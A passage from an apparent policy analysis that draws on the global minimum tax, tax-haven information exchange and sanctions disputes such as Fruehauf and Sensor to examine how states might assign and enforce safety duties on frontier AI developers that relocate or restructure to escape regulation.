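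The minimum tax reduces the gain from shifting profits but does not remove it. A group that shifts 100 of profit from a country with a 25% rate to one with no tax used to save 25 and now saves 10. Smaller groups can still save the full 25, and *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) notes that more than €300 billion of multinationals' profits fall outside the tax.

### How a host can return the money

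A host can also collect the full 15 and give some of it back as a grant, which the tax rules generally count as extra income, not as a reduction in tax. A grant of 10 raises the subsidiary's income to 110 and the tax it should pay to 16.5. It therefore owes another 1.5, but after the grant its net payment to governments is only 6.5, compared with the original 5.

The rules forbid benefits related to the top-up tax, so a host country can't openly refund it. The country can still offer permitted grants and certain tax credits to companies that, for example, build research centres. Vella expects countries that competed aggressively before the reform to keep competing this way, and Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that some companies are restructuring around the tax.

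The allowances also leave room for tax competition. In a sample that OECD economists studied, they exempted about 30% of profit in the first year and about 20% after ten years. That room is partly deliberate, because governments disagreed about whether the tax should discourage companies from moving real factories and staff or only from moving profits on paper.

### The exception for American groups

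The United States had accepted the 2021 agreement, but President Trump rejected it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress then considered retaliatory taxes against countries that used the third charge, the one other states can collect. In June 2025 the G7, seven large rich economies, agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parents, and Congress dropped the taxes.

The wider group of 147 countries and territories adopted the arrangement in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that it exempts American groups from the charges by the parent's state and by other states, on the grounds that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits adequately. Host states can still collect their own top-up taxes from them. Any country with suitable tax laws can qualify for the exemption, but RSM, an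 accounting network, says only the United States did when the package came out.

Congress enacted the main American minimum tax on foreign subsidiaries in 2017 and strengthened it in 2025. Whether it is equivalent to the global rules depends on how it adds up foreign income. Suppose an American group has one foreign subsidiary that earns 100 and pays 5 in tax, and another, in a different country, that earns 100 and pays 25. The global rules apply to each country separately, so the group would owe another 10 on its income in the first. The American tax applies to the two incomes combined. At the 2026 rate of about 12.6%, the tax on 200 is 25.2, and the group can subtract 90% of the 30 it has already paid, which is 27. Ignoring some limits on those credits, the group owes nothing more.

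If the first host doesn't collect the missing 10, an American group can therefore keep it, but a French group cannot. The exception makes the ultimate parent's nationality valuable again and could give a foreign group a reason to become American.

Zorka Milin, a corporate transparency campaigner quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, says the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. Without a deal, American retaliation might have persuaded many countries to abandon the tax. The countries have promised to review the arrangement, and the law firm Skadden (2026) says the review should finish by 2029.

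### What the minimum tax has achieved so far

The OECD estimates that the global minimum tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, 2024. That is 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, according to a news-agency story published by the radio station WDEZ. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the tax, points out in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* that in 2024 the OECD had projected 6.5% to 8.1%.

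The OECD's *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* estimates the tax's effect by comparing groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The larger groups' tax rates rose, but there was limited evidence of any effect on investment or jobs. That is encouraging, but groups near the threshold may not behave like the largest technology companies, which can spend much more on tax planning. The study also covers only the first year, before most countries had begun to apply the third charge, so it can't show how well that backstop works when both the host and the parent's state refuse to act.

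### Bank deposits in tax havens

Efforts to stop individuals from hiding money abroad provide longer-term evidence of what happens when some havens cooperate and others don't. In April 2009 the G20, a group of major economies, threatened sanctions against tax havens that did not each sign at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. By the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300 in total.

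Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, examined confidential data on deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. The data showed, for example, how much money French residents held in Switzerland each quarter. A treaty between a haven and the depositor's country reduced those deposits by about 11%. Most of the money moved to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country, and two years after the treaty campaign began, the havens' total deposits were as large as before.

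A wealth manager was secretly recorded discussing what to do with $160 million that one of France's richest people held in two undeclared Swiss accounts. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The owner brought the money home only after the press published the recordings.

The treaties were weak partly because a government could request information only about a specific person it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made only 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted that more than 19,000 of its American clients had undeclared accounts. Havens could also meet the target of 12 treaties more easily by signing with each other, which did nothing to help France or Germany find evaders. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were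 with other havens.

The data include companies' deposits and do not always show who ultimately owns a shell company, so the estimates of individual evasion are uncertain. Johannesen and Zucman still concluded that one agreement covering all the havens would work better than separate treaties.

Governments later moved closer to that. From 2017, around 100 countries began automatically sending one another data on foreigners' bank accounts. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory, a research group directed by Zucman, estimated that offshore evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in less than ten years. Havens still held wealth equal to about a tenth of the world's annual output, but in the group's central estimate only about a quarter of it escaped tax. Another study by the economists Casi, Spengel and Stage found that automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens by 14%, and that some money appeared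 to move to the United States, which had not joined the system.

The number of participating countries is therefore a poor measure of success. It would also be a poor measure for AI safety duties, unless those countries agreed on what to do about developers that moved elsewhere.

### Topping up a weak safety law

One option is for safety duties to follow the same order as tax collection. If a country's safety law fell short of an agreed minimum, the state of the developer's parent could add the missing duties. If that state did not, the states where the developer did business could add them.

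Suppose a group of countries agrees that a frontier developer should arrange outside testing before it first uses a model, even internally, and should report serious incidents within 72 hours. Devco moves its headquarters from D to G, which has no testing duty and allows 15 days for reports. G could adopt the agreed duties itself. If it didn't, country C, where Holdco is registered, would require Holdco to make Devco arrange the outside testing and report within 72 hours. If C also did nothing, country F could impose the duties through Saleco as a condition of selling there. In each case, Devco would owe the same duties as before the move.

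No government or researcher appears to have proposed this for safety duties, so it is only an analogy with tax. The nearest ideas borrow different parts of it:

- The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* would extend the minimum tax itself to AI profits.
- Garbarino, in *The International Tax Regulatory Approach as a Model for Platform Content Moderation*, uses tax cooperation as a model for online platforms.
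- *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 proposal for an international organisation that would certify whether states meet common standards for overseeing AI.

Certification could show that G's law is too weak, but it would not by itself make C or F responsible for supplying the missing duty. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, discusses the wider choice a government faces when it sees companies evading its rules. It can tolerate some evasion or extend the rules across borders, but extending them risks a patchwork of conflicting laws.

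### Where a safety duty differs from a tax

A tax authority can collect unpaid tax later, with interest, but no later payment could undo a disaster caused by an untested AI model. Large groups had until the end of June 2026 to file their first minimum-tax returns for 2024. If safety reporting followed the same schedule, a model released in January 2024 without a required test could have been in use for two and a half years before anyone noticed the test was missing.

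A safety top-up would therefore have to apply before the model was used. The participating countries could decide in advance whose laws met the minimum, much as they already judge whether a host's top-up tax qualifies. If G's law didn't meet it, C's duty would apply from the day Devco moved, even if G had not yet failed in a particular case. C would still need a regulator that could review test results within days, which a country that mainly registers holding companies may not have.

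Safety rules also have no equivalent of the 15% minimum tax rate, so officials can't measure how far a country's testing regime falls short the way they can subtract a 5% tax rate from 15%. Some duties do have numbers, such as the deadline for reporting an incident, and officials can easily check whether a law requires outside testing, but judging whether the tests are any good is much harder. G might require every developer to hire an outside tester and then accept a two-page report from a friendly one, much as a country might collect a tax and pay it back as a grant.

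Even for the 15% minimum tax, governments needed long and complicated rules to define the income it applies to. A safety minimum could start with a short list of duties that are easy to verify and add others as testing methods improve. But a fixed list might discourage countries from trying something better. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions less experimentation as one downside of international coordination.

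It is also easier to get money from a parent than action. Holdco could pay a tax on Devco's profit without entering Devco's offices, but it would need Devco's engineers to test the model. A parent's state can also tax the parent in proportion to its stake. If Devco's own profit were undertaxed by 10, C would charge Holdco only 6, because Holdco owns 60% of Devco. A safety test can't be divided by ownership share, so C would have to rely on Holdco's control of Devco.

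The host also has less reason to go first. Ireland gains billions of euros by topping up its own tax, but for G, strengthening safety law would mostly create work. G would get earlier warning of incidents and could charge developers for supervision, as New York can, but those benefits may not outweigh the hope of attracting a developer. C and F would probably bear more of the burden than they would in the tax system.

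Finally, the United States could ask for the same exemption it won in tax. Most leading developers outside China have American parents, so if they were exempt, the top-up would cover few companies. Other countries might accept American safety law as equivalent, but they would need to check it duty by duty. Otherwise, a strict rule on one risk could make up for having no rule on another, as with the pooled tax. Those countries would also need the right to end the exemption if the United States later weakened its law, and waiting three years for a review would be too slow.

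## When several states claim the same developer

The global minimum tax sets the order in which countries may collect. Safety law has no such order, so all six countries in the example group could claim jurisdiction over Devco at once. Country A could base its claim on Fund's stake, B on the founders' votes, C on Devco's registration, D on its headquarters, E on the chips and F on the customers.

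Often this would only mean more paperwork, since Devco can send the same incident report to six offices. Overlapping claims become a serious problem when one state forbids what another requires. Companies with owners in one country and offices in another have faced such conflicts since at least the 1960s.

### Fruehauf and the Chinese trucks

In December 1964 Fruehauf France agreed to supply equipment to Berliet, the largest French truck manufacturer. Fruehauf France's American parent, Fruehauf Corporation, held two-thirds of the shares and controlled five of the eight board seats. *Extraterritoriality of Export Controls* (Rizor 1989) recounts that the US Treasury learned a month later that the trucks were going to China, which was under an American embargo, and ordered the parent to make its subsidiary suspend the contract. The embargo covered any company that an American company owned or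 controlled, and the parent and its senior officials risked criminal penalties.

Berliet refused to cancel the contract. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf France's exports, and breaking the contract could have led to more than five million francs in damages and the loss of over 600 jobs. The French directors sued, and a commercial court put a temporary administrator in charge of Fruehauf France for three months to carry out the contract. The Paris appeal court upheld the decision in 1965.

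The French judges relied on a doctrine that lets a court overturn a majority's decision if it goes against the company's interest, and found that the American directors had acted only to protect themselves from punishment at home. They did not rule on how far American law could reach. The Treasury then decided not to penalise anyone because, with the administrator in charge, the parent no longer controlled its subsidiary.

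So a state that regulates through control depends on the host state's courts to leave the controller in charge. If B ordered the founders to hold back a model that D's government wanted released, a court in D could appoint an administrator for Devco. The founders would keep their votes in Holdco but temporarily lose the power over Devco that B was relying on.

### The Soviet pipeline and Sensor

The next big clash involved several governments. In December 1981, after Poland's military rulers declared martial law, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those using American technology under licence. The main target was a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments supported the project, and their companies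 had signed contracts before the equipment needed American permission.

In a formal protest, the European Community (1982) argued that American ownership did not make a European company American. It complained that the United States had "pressed into service" European companies to carry out American trade policy. It cited *Barcelona Traction* and admitted that the case was about which state may protect a company, but argued that it reflected a general principle. This reads too much into the judgment, which did not decide who may regulate a company.

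France requisitioned the equipment, Britain ordered four companies to deliver, and Italy and West Germany encouraged theirs to do the same. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984) describes the case of Dresser France, which a Dallas company owned through a Liechtenstein company. Dresser France had contracted to supply 21 compressors, and it shipped three of them on 26 August 1982. Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department applied for an order cutting Dresser France off from all American exports. The department got the order that day, but officials narrowed it to oil and gas equipment 12 days later.

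Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, obeyed the US government and refused to deliver geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French buyer supplying the Soviet Union. On 17 September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them. The case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the possible grounds for American jurisdiction that the court considered: nationality, the protective principle and effects.

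The court rejected all of them. Sensor was Dutch because it was formed under Dutch law, and a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States used the same test. The court did not accept that a foreign policy dispute over Poland threatened American security in the sense the protective principle requires, or that Dutch exports to the Soviet Union had direct and substantial effects in the United States. The ruling has limited authority because a court of first instance made it in urgent proceedings, but few courts have dealt so directly with jurisdiction based on ownership.

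Reagan lifted the June measures in November 1982, although conditions in Poland had not improved. Rizor cites an estimate that those measures alone had cost the United States $850 million, equivalent to 25,000 jobs.

Both disputes concerned orders to stop a sale that the host state wanted. Most safety duties would cause less conflict, because D has little reason to object if B makes Devco run an extra test. But D might well object if B also demanded Devco's security files, or if B's regulator could delay a model that D's hospitals were waiting for.

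### Blocking statutes

After disputes like these, some governments passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies from complying with certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute attracted little or no attention until 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran (Mooring, Hesselink and Padberg, 2021, *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure*).

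The EU statute lists foreign laws that companies incorporated in the EU may not comply with unless the European Commission gives permission. The Commission can give permission if refusing to comply would seriously damage the company or the EU. EU courts will not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and companies can sue to recover losses that those laws cause them.

The EU statute also covers foreign-owned companies. The United States requires American-owned subsidiaries abroad to follow its Iran rules, so a French subsidiary of an American company can break American law by trading with Iran and EU law by refusing to trade.

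In practice the company can avoid this conflict by ending its trade with Iran for commercial reasons. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. Even if it cannot, national courts must consider whether continuing the contract would cost it too much.

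Companies also tend to obey whichever government they fear more. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in August 2018, the same month the EU added the restored American sanctions to its list. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) describes a later case in which the mere threat of American sanctions led the Dutch-Swiss company Allseas to suspend work on the Nord Stream 2 pipeline almost immediately. The EU statute could not have helped Allseas because it did not list the American law behind that threat.

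### China's measures

China has built a broader system. Under rules from January 2021, its commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with a foreign law, and a company that loses money because another company complied can sue that company. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) lists later measures, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 and implementing regulations in 2025 that added exit bans and the seizure of intellectual property.

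The latest addition, Decree 835 of April 2026, sets out how officials identify foreign measures they consider improper. Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* explains that the decree forbids anyone inside or outside China to comply with those measures. It also creates a "Malicious Entity List" and a right to claim damages, according to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026). The decree makes wide claims for China too, which can assert jurisdiction over activities with an "appropriate connection" to the country, as reported by RegFollower, a regulatory news site.

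China has already used these powers. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes the commerce ministry's first blocking order, against American sanctions. CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice* reports that the government has also responded twice under the decree to EU investigations into foreign subsidies. The EU bases those investigations on a company's business in the European market, so a safety law based on market access rather than ownership could meet the same resistance.

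Chinese courts are also willing to apply these laws to foreign companies. In a decision that China's Supreme People's Court published in June 2026, the Shanghai Maritime Court awarded damages against a Singaporean shipping carrier. The carrier had refused to transport goods made by Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, because Hikvision is on the US Entity List. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) notes that neither party to the contract was from mainland China and that they had chosen Singapore law. The court held that the parties could not contract out of the Chinese statute.

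A dispute over supplier audits is closer to AI safety. In August 2026 China barred organisations and individuals in China from dealing with the Responsible Business Alliance, an American body that it accused of supporting American sanctions related to Xinjiang. Many multinationals use the alliance's platform to check their suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List* (2026) notes that customers, and sometimes foreign authorities, expect the audits that companies in China can no longer get through the alliance.

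A safety auditor could end up in the same position. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for independent audits. If China blacklisted the audit firm, a developer in Hangzhou would have to drop the firm or disobey China. It could look for another firm, but only a few may be qualified to audit a frontier developer.

### Objections to following ownership

The European Community's complaint in 1982 still applies. People in D elect a government to decide how companies there should behave, and B's voters have no obvious right to overrule that government just because the founders of a holding company come from B.

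One reply is that B can impose the duty on the founders, who are its own nationals, and leave Devco to D. The EU now does something similar. Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025) describes a rule requiring EU companies to use their "best efforts" to ensure that businesses they own or control abroad do not undermine the EU's sanctions on Russia. Under the regulation's recitals, a parent need only do what is feasible, which foreign law may limit. This brings the EU closer to the American approach it condemned in 1982, though it still doesn't treat the foreign subsidiary as European.

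A best-efforts duty would avoid another Fruehauf, because B would not punish the founders for failing to do something that D's courts had prevented. But D could then easily protect Devco by passing a law against cooperating with B, and Devco might even ask for one. Appleton reports that the Reagan administration accused Dresser France of encouraging the French government to requisition its compressors. B could reduce this risk by refusing to excuse founders who had lobbied for the conflicting law.

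Ownership rules can also provoke retaliation, as Washington found in 1982 and foreign companies in China are finding now. This is a good reason to be careful, but other rules can provoke retaliation too, as China's response to the EU's subsidy investigations shows. Retaliation probably depends more on how much a rule costs the other country than on whether it applies through ownership. A duty to publish a safety framework costs very little, while an order to withdraw a model could cost billions of dollars.

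The fairness objection is harder to answer. A rule based on ownership gives authority to countries whose people have money to invest. If an American fund bought control of a start-up in Nairobi, American safety law would apply in Kenya, but Kenyan investors are unlikely to buy control of OpenAI and bring it under Kenyan law. Rules based on compute or headquarters also favour the United States. A rule based on market access spreads authority more widely, though a government with a small market has little leverage.

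Host countries can sometimes benefit from the law of a foreign owner's home country. The Zambian villagers in *Vedanta* chose to sue the mining company's parent in England, and a country with no AI safety regulator might welcome an experienced foreign regulator's supervision of the developer. The fairest arrangement would let the host decide whether it wants that help.

Rizor suggests a narrower use of ownership, a "doctrine of evasion" that borrows from tax law and is meant to close loopholes without intruding on other states. Applied to AI, it could let B regulate Devco abroad if the founders moved it to escape B's safety duties, but not if Devco was always in D. B would have to show why the founders moved the company, which could take years. It could avoid this by instead covering any developer that left B within a fixed period, such as the past five years.

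### One regulator first, with others in reserve

If several states have a reasonable claim, they need a way to decide who acts. The European Community proposed weighing the interests of the states involved. It cited American court decisions that considered factors such as the companies' nationality, where the conduct took place and how likely each state was to secure compliance. It argued that the American government should weigh these interests when it makes a rule, because courts might have no power to review the substance of measures like the pipeline restrictions.

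For Devco, most of these factors point to D. Devco's managers and engineers work there, and D can inspect the offices. The other states could treat D as the primary regulator and act only if D failed to.

EU data protection law already has a system of this kind. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases, and authorities elsewhere can object to its draft decisions. If they can't agree, a board of all the authorities makes a binding decision. In urgent cases, another authority can act on its own territory for up to three months. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in early 2023, so no authority had the lead, and Italy's authority could act against ChatGPT by itself.

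The lead authority is often Ireland's, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Critics have accused it of being slow and lenient. In 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of European users' data to the United States, but the board disagreed, and in 2023 the Irish authority had to fine Meta €1.2 billion. D could have a similar conflict of interest if Devco were one of its largest taxpayers, and there is no international AI board to overrule D.

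The reserve powers would therefore need clear triggers. Suppose Devco reports a serious incident. D could have 30 days to open an investigation and share its findings. If D didn't, F could suspend the model in its own market for 90 days and B could question the founders. E would still require Cloudco to report large training runs, since D cannot inspect the chips.

### Recognising another state's rules

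Under mutual recognition, F would treat a developer that complies with D's law as complying with F's, and D would do the same for developers from F. Devco would write one safety framework, and F would not have to review it.

California's SB 53 allows limited, one-sided deference to federal rules. A state office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent if it is at least roughly as strict as California's, and developers can then choose to report under that rule instead.

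As with a safety top-up, officials can compare reporting deadlines more easily than the quality of tests. Recognition can also end suddenly. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements that recognised American protection of personal data, in 2015 and 2020, leaving thousands of companies to find another legal basis for their transfers. An AI agreement should therefore provide that, if recognition ends, full duties in F take effect after a transition period.

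### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Mutual recognition between 30 countries would take 435 separate agreements if each pair negotiated its own. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a single international organisation certify states, rather than companies or models, by checking whether each state's oversight met common standards. Members could ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if any part of the supply chain used AI, and could refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Certification could require states to apply these restrictions, so that certified countries could not profit by trading with uncertified ones.

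Aviation offers a partial precedent. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight of its airlines fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Because the restriction applied to all Mexican airlines, however well run, the industry had a reason to press its government for better oversight.

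An import ban would be much harder to apply to AI. Customs officers can see which country certified an airline, but they can't tell whether a shirt factory used a chatbot to plan its production. Because more than a billion people use AI, the ban could cover nearly everything an uncertified country exports.

Chips are a more practical target. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their frontier AI regulation. He argues that chip suppliers are concentrated enough for this to work. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with each have six to 59 manufacturers. The agreement would start with a registry of chips and later add random audits.

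The proposal depends on the states that control the chip supply. China makes some of its own chips and would have less to lose from exclusion. The United States would be a member and the most important supplier, so an agency that refused to certify American regulation would be challenging the country it relied on to enforce its decisions. Belfield also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and acknowledges that the case for the proposal would be much weaker if it didn't.

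Even with certification, states would still need connecting factors to determine which developers each was responsible for. Belfield describes domestic regimes that cover both training in a state and companies headquartered there. If Devco moved its headquarters to an uncertified country, G, but kept renting chips in E, E would still regulate the training. If Devco tried to move the training too, it would struggle to get new chips into G. It could still copy a finished model to G and run it on chips already there.

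### Which moves defeat which tests

Suppose Devco and its owners want to escape safety duties and consider one move at a time. State C covers Devco if it is registered there, D if its managers direct it from there, E if it trains its model there, and F if it sells the model there. State A covers any company in which one of its nationals has an economic share of at least 25%, calculated by multiplying the stakes along the ownership chain. State B covers any company that its nationals control, by votes or in practice.

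| Move | Compute (E) | Market (F) | Registration (C) | Headquarters (D) | Ownership share (A) | Control (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change registration | Holds | Holds | Defeated | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Move headquarters | Holds | Holds | Holds | Defeated | Holds | Holds |
| Rent chips elsewhere | Defeated | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Leave a market | Holds | Defeated | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
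| Sell down a stake | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Defeated | Defeated only if the power goes too |
| Insert a shell | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Defeated only if it hides the owner | Defeated only if it hides the controller |

Each of the first four moves defeats one test without affecting the others, because the places where a company is registered, directed, supplied with chips and paid by customers are largely independent of one another, and none of them depends on who holds its shares. Selling shares or hiding them behind a shell company weakens only the ownership tests.

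Changing registration is fairly cheap, while leaving F would cost Devco $100 million a year in sales. Fund would have to cut its stake in Holdco from 60% to less than about 42% to fall below A's threshold.

The founders could drop below half of Holdco's votes by selling less than 1.5% of its shares, because each of their shares has so many votes. They would probably still control Holdco with the remaining votes widely divided, so B's test needs to cover control in practice.

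The table also assumes that Devco makes only one move. Real companies can make several in succession, as Manus did before China ordered its sale undone. A sale of the whole company to a foreign buyer would defeat both A's and B's tests, and the buyer could then move the headquarters too.

### "Any of" and "all of"

A legislature can apply the duties to any developer that meets at least one of these tests (an "any of" rule) or only to developers that meet all of them (an "all of" rule).

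Suppose D covers any developer that is headquartered in D, trains there, sells there or has a controlling owner there. Devco would have to break all four links to escape. If D covered only developers with all four links, Devco could escape by breaking whichever one was cheapest to break. Adding tests to an "all of" rule therefore weakens it, because each test gives developers another way out.

The reverse is true when a rule grants a benefit, because companies then want to qualify. For the AI Diffusion Rule's top tier, both a buyer's location and its headquarters had to qualify, so renting a building in Germany would not have been enough alone. Legislators should generally use "any of" to impose a duty and "all of" to grant an exemption from one.

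The drawback of "any of" rules is duplication. If all six countries in the example group adopted broad ones, Devco could owe safety duties in each. The burden would depend on the duty. Publishing the same framework six times takes almost no extra work, but filing six incident reports with different forms and deadlines would distract Devco's engineers when they should be dealing with the incident.

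Testing is worse, because if each of the six countries required its own two-week test with exclusive access to the model, Devco would wait 12 weeks instead of two. Approvals would be the most serious problem, because any one country could block a release. If each regulator independently approved 95% of models on the first attempt, only about 74% of models would get all six approvals on the first attempt. Sharing confidential test results with six governments would also give spies more places to steal them from.

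States could keep the broad coverage and reduce these costs by sharing some duties and leaving others to one state. Any state with a real link to Devco could require it to publish its framework and report incidents, preferably on a common form. D alone would arrange outside tests and approve releases, and the other states would accept its decisions unless one of the triggers for their reserve powers applied. A passive stake like Fund's could justify a duty to disclose the stake, but not a seventh set of tests.

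Countries also need to coordinate their fines. If Devco failed to report an incident and each of the six countries fined it 3% of its worldwide revenue, it would owe 18%, or $900 million on revenue of $5 billion. Each country could instead subtract from its fine what Devco had already paid elsewhere for the same failure, as tax authorities often do with foreign tax.
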